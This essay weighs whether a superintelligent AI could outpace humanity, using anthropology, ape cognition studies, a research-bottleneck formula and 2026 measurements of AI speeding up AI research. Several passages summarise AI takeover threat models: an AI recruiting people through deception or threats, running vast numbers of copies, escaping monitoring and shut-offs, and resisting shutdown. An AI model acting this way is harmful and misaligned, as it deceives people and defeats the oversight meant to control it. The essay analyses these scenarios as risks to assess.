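Homo sapiens had large brains for hundreds of thousands of years before it had farms, metals or writing. Over that time it built up cumulative culture, the knowledge and skill that grow over generations because people learn from one another. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that our species owes its dominance to this more than to individual brainpower. He cites the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran out of supplies in the Australian interior in 1861. They ate nardoo, a fern that Aboriginal people there used as food, but didn't prepare it properly, and both men died. Their companion John King survived because Aboriginal people took him in. The explorers' intelligence was not enough for them to work out in a few weeks what others had learned over generations. On Henrich's view, a band of humans who grew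 up with no inherited knowledge might have had little advantage over Australopithecus.

In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. Some tasks were physical (space, quantity and cause) and others social (learning by watching, communicating and reading intentions). *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that children and chimpanzees did about equally well on the physical tasks, while children did much better than both ape species on the social ones. The children got about three-quarters of the social tasks right and the apes about a third. Herrmann's team concluded that humans don't simply have more general intelligence than apes.

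The result compares children with chimpanzees that were ten years old on average, so it doesn't show that adult humans reason about physical things no better than chimpanzees. The tasks may also be too coarse to detect some differences between apes and children. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the same tasks to 18 macaques and baboons, which scored much like the apes.

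Someone who accepts all of Henrich's evidence can still reply that culture needs a brain capable of it. Chimpanzees in the Taï Forest of Ivory Coast have cracked nuts with stones for around 4,300 years, according to Proffitt and colleagues, while people have gone from bronze to computers. The children's lead in social learning may itself come from a difference between brains. Social learning is also not clearly separate from other kinds of intelligence. In *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016) found that Sumatran orangutans in zoos solved problems better than Bornean ones, whose species is more solitary in the wild. This fits the idea that selection for learning from others also improves learning alone.

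Yudkowsky himself raises a difficulty with this reply. If the ability to accumulate knowledge is a threshold, crossing it may have given our ancestors an enormous gain that no later mind can repeat. He answers that humans may have only just crossed it, since AIs could copy themselves and pass on whole skills perfectly. He allows that going from no accumulation to a little might matter more than going from a little to a lot, but cites the printing press as evidence against this. The press only improved an ability people already had, yet it was followed by larger gains than writing or speech had brought.

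In his scenario, the AI also starts from existing human technology, so it would not need to rebuild two million years of culture. This answers the worry that a lone mind is helpless, but it makes the Australopithecus comparison a worse fit, because humanity would already have the recorded knowledge its opponent starts with, whereas Australopithecus would have lacked its opponent's culture. To pull ahead, the AI would have to use that knowledge better than we do or add to it faster. It would also lack some of what people never wrote down. People learned to prepare nardoo from relatives, for example, not from books.

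Differences among scientists suggest that making better use of the same accumulated knowledge can matter a great deal. Von Neumann shared his colleagues' culture and, as Yudkowsky notes, apparently had nothing like twice the average person's brain. His scientific output was still far more than twice the average, although he did not come to rule his colleagues.

Experiments could settle part of this dispute. Moore (2025), in *Information-seeking in humans and great apes*, discusses a proposal that human babies become such keen social learners because they can't move around by themselves and spend their first year watching their caregivers. If so, some of the gap that Herrmann's team found comes from experience in infancy. Researchers could test this by comparing babies who start crawling at different ages. Ancient DNA can show whether an extinct population was already in trouble when Homo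 sapiens arrived. *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals* finds that the last Neanderthals in Europe were genetically very similar, which fits the demographic explanation.

Tests on AI systems could show how much a mind gains by going beyond the human level, which fossils and children cannot. Researchers would need to give a stronger and a weaker system the same library and tools and measure how much more the stronger one got done.

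## Whether an AI could get centuries ahead of humanity

The twenty-first century's advantage over the eleventh came from what billions of people built in between, not from better brains. An AI would start with today's technology, so even if it were far smarter than we are, it would still have to invent and build a great deal that doesn't exist yet before people stopped it or caught up.

### If power comes from technology

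The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as normal technology* (2025) that the thing to measure is power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, rather than intelligence. Modern humans differ little from ancestral humans in biology, but they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. In that sense, they are already "superintelligent" compared with people who lived before technology.

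On this view, gaps like the one between the eleventh and twenty-first centuries come from technology rather than superior minds. If technology gives power, people who use AI gain power from it too. Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with its help.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that chess is an exception, since a person working with a chess engine can hardly do better than defer to it. They attribute this to speed, which they think matters in few real tasks. Where it does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and people keep control of the whole system. They also predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Both skills would be useful to an AI that had to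 work through human helpers, so if these predictions clearly failed, it would greatly strengthen Yudkowsky's case.

The point about people using AI is a good reply to anyone who imagines humanity facing a superintelligence without AI's help. It is weaker if the superintelligence is opposed to us. AIs as capable as the superintelligence may share its aims, particularly if they were built with the same methods, and the AIs we can trust may be much less capable. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, considers a version of this reply in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He thinks that spreading AI among many companies and governments would not protect anyone if the AIs had goals of their own and were willing to coordinate.

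Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI capabilities to keep growing indefinitely, but they think people can keep capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power by limiting what each system can access, monitoring it and building in automatic shut-offs. Someone can agree with them and still think that a superintelligence that escaped those controls would defeat humanity.

### A modern army without its factories

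In 2011 the writer James Erwin posted a story online about a unit of 2,200 US Marines who arrive near Rome in 23 BC with tanks, rifles and grenades, but no way to get more fuel or ammunition. Popular Mechanics asked Adrian Goldsworthy, a historian of the Roman army, about the scenario. Rome had nearly 330,000 legionaries, and their armour would be useless against rifle rounds. Goldsworthy expected the Marines to devastate the Romans for a few days, run out of supplies and eventually lose. But he thought a fast-moving force with modern knowledge of strategy could destabilise the empire and encourage civil war, though it could never control a city of a million people.

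A participant in an online debate about AI risk made the same point about knowledge. A modern engineer in ancient Rome might know how to refine petroleum and design circuits, but he could not make a single computer processor, even if he enslaved everyone on the continent, because a processor requires machines and materials that require other machines. With patience and luck he might get something working within a century, and the Romans would have that century to stop him. Someone replied that a mind running on a computer could plan for thousands of subjective years before people had finished discussing the threat. The response was that the engineer needs a century of other people's work, and thinking faster would hardly shorten it.

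An AI would probably be better placed than the stranded engineer. The Marines could not have bought diesel in Rome, but an AI today would find chip factories, power stations and laboratories already running. Karnofsky describes how an AI without a body might use them. It could earn money online and recruit people through promises, deception or threats, and those people could rent servers and buy property for it. But its suppliers would belong to the side it was fighting, and would presumably stop supplying it if they understood what it was doing. Goldsworthy's remark about civil war applies here, because an AI with human allies would be in something like Cortés's position in Mexico.

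Existing industry, however, mostly supplies existing products. A real army from two centuries in the future would carry machines built with tools from a few decades earlier, which were built with older tools, and so on back to the present. An AI starting now would have our tools but would have to make or bypass all the later ones. The biological route that Yudkowsky suggested in TIME is an attempt to bypass them, since living cells already assemble complicated things from molecules and copy themselves. His critics can fairly ask how many experiments would fail before one worked.

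### Winning by numbers

Karnofsky doubts that an AI would need to be centuries ahead to defeat humanity. He imagines a system that arrives around 2036 and can do roughly what a person working remotely from a computer can do. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it. Using cost estimates from a report by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, he estimates that the computing power used for training could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is over a hundred times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more hardware.

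If this is right, a superintelligence might not be necessary, because the number of AIs also contributes to the capability gap. But the argument also moves away from Yudkowsky's comparisons. Karnofsky imagines a huge population of highly skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. That is alarming, but the outcome is less obvious than in a fight between the eleventh century and the twenty-first. The copies would also depend on servers that people could switch off. Karnofsky grants that this would make things harder for them, though he thinks a large population of AIs would probably find a way to protect itself from shutdown.

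Copies of an AI speed up research less than their number suggests, because researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work and have to wait for one another's results. A single mind that thinks ten times faster avoids much of this. Yudkowsky imagines a civilisation that thinks millions of times faster than ours, which would have both many minds and fast ones. This raises the question of what its research would still have to wait for.

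### How much of the work has to wait

A simple formula helps here. It is only an illustration, and engineers know it as Amdahl's law, which they use to work out how much a computer gains from extra processors. Let *T* be the years of progress an AI needs at the normal human pace, *k* the factor by which it speeds up thinking, and *s* the share of the work that nothing can speed up, such as waiting for cells to grow or concrete to set. The time it needs is

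*T* × [(1 − *s*)/*k* + *s*].

The table shows how many years the AI would need if *T* is 200 years, roughly the time industrial societies took to build up most of their military lead over the eleventh century.

| Speed-up of thinking (*k*) | *s* = 0.5 | *s* = 0.1 | *s* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110 | 38 | 22 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 20 | 2.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 20 | 2 |

Once an AI thinks a thousand times faster than we do, further speed hardly matters. If *s* is the share of the work that faster thinking can't speed up, the overall speed-up can never exceed 1/*s*. An AI that thinks a million times faster than we do would still need about twenty years to do two centuries of human work if *s* is a tenth, and about two years if *s* is a hundredth. People who agree about how fast an AI would think can therefore disagree by decades about when it would be dangerous, mostly because they disagree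 about *s*.

Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence suggests a large *s*. Electric generators brought factories little benefit for nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. AlphaZero, a program that learns games by playing against itself, mastered chess in hours. Self-driving cars also improve through repeated practice, but they took over two decades to develop because they could not safely practise on real roads at full scale. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, yet it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Better AI models do not remove these delays, and Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast.

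A superintelligence opposed to humanity could avoid some of these delays. It would not need customers to change their habits or a regulator to approve its products, and it might have no scruples about experimenting on people. (Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis.) It would still have to wait for physical processes, and working in secret would add delays that an ordinary company doesn't face.

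Some historical delays also came from mistakes that better thinking might have prevented. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a sepsis-detection tool from the health software company Epic that seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. They say this shows why complex systems need slow testing in the real world. But someone who examined the data carefully enough could have found the flaw without treating any patients, so the years people spent on trial and error are an upper estimate of the time a much better thinker would need.

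The research organisation Forethought expects much less waiting. Its *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that once AI can do the work of human researchers, technology will more likely than not advance by a century in under a decade. If the AI thinks very fast, that corresponds to an *s* of about 0.1 or less.

Forethought reaches that conclusion with a different model, in which discoveries become harder as the easy ones run out and extra researchers get in one another's way. In this model, total research effort must grow about 600-fold over ten years to produce a century of progress. Even in Forethought's conservative scenario, AI research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches human effort, which leaves a lot of room for error. The least secure step is Forethought's assumption that the need for experiments and equipment raises the required effort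 tenfold. If some experiments can't be sped up, no amount of extra thinking can make up for the delay.

Forethought gives reasons to expect AIs to make rapid progress. They could reanalyze existing data and replace some physical experiments with simulations. They could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work on choosing the best experiments, and people would have strong reasons to build more laboratories for them. Forethought also points out that overall progress is an average, so mathematics, computer science and computational biology could advance much faster than particle physics and drug development.

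In a war, the AI would need to be far ahead in something it could use as a weapon, so its average lead across all fields is the wrong measure. A century of progress in pure mathematics, for example, does not produce a tank. Because the AI would not need to be ahead in everything, it could choose a field where experiments are quick.

Forethought expects factories to speed up later, when robots can build more robots and the power stations to run them. In 2025 it judged general-purpose robots about as dextrous as an extremely drunk person, and it expected a gradual start because people would have to help build the first good robots. Even a hostile AI would have a reason to wait until robots could replace people, because killing everyone sooner would leave nobody to keep its power stations running.

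Human institutions would also have trouble keeping up. Forethought compares a tenfold acceleration to living through the last century's technological change while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At that pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. An AI twenty years ahead might beat governments that needed five years to agree on a response, so Yudkowsky's conclusion could be true even if his comparison exaggerates how far ahead the AI would be.

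### The pace of AI research in 2026

The best measurements of *s* so far come from AI research, where the main delay is waiting for computing time to test ideas. Between August and October 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The speedup estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included.

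Anthropic had the right to redact METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore can't check the part of the report that bears most directly on *s*.

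Cotra (2026), who now works at METR but had no part in the assessment, estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* how much faster the researchers themselves must be working. She reasons that progress comes from both better algorithms and more computing power for training, so to double the overall pace, algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments, and if the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or about four to nine times. Since ideas also get harder to find, she estimates a speedup of roughly ten times, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times.

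So researchers who work ten times faster may produce only twice the progress. With those numbers, the formula gives an *s* of about 0.44. If that share were fixed and applied to technology in general, 200 years of progress would take almost ninety years even with infinitely fast thinking. O'Shei (2026) similarly argues in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* that faster coding shifts the bottleneck to hardware and checking results.

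Cotra's own model has no such ceiling. In it, extra labour can partly make up for scarce experiments, for instance through better choices of which to run. A hundredfold increase in labour makes the search for algorithms ten times faster. If the same relation held for all technology, up to a millionfold increase in labour, progress would be a thousand times faster, and 200 years of it would take about ten weeks. Nobody has evidence that the relation holds that far. But the same figures from Anthropic are compatible with both this estimate and the other model's ninety years, so they are weak evidence about a mind millions of times faster than ours.

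The role of hardware is also disputed. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, looks instead at the computing power used for experiments. A company has a strong incentive to buy more of it when its researchers become faster, and he calculates that allowing for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. On his account, physical equipment still limits progress, but Anthropic can overcome the limit by buying more. An AI working in secret would find it harder to do this, and governments could make it harder still by restricting computing power for research, a policy Tadepalli thinks his result supports.

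Forecasters have recently underestimated the pace of AI progress. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who commented on Cotra's post, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. Mowshowitz and Cotra say that a naive extrapolation of METR's result leads to AI that improves itself without human help, or to superintelligence, within about a year. That would support Yudkowsky's premise that someone builds a superintelligence. It would be much weaker evidence of how quickly a superintelligence could turn new ideas into weapons, because METR's evidence comes mostly from tasks with clear answers that a computer can check.

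Further measurements at AI companies could soon show which model is closer to the truth for AI research. If AI speeds up researchers' labour a hundredfold and *s* stays near 0.44, progress will remain at little more than twice its old pace. On Cotra's model, progress should become several times faster.
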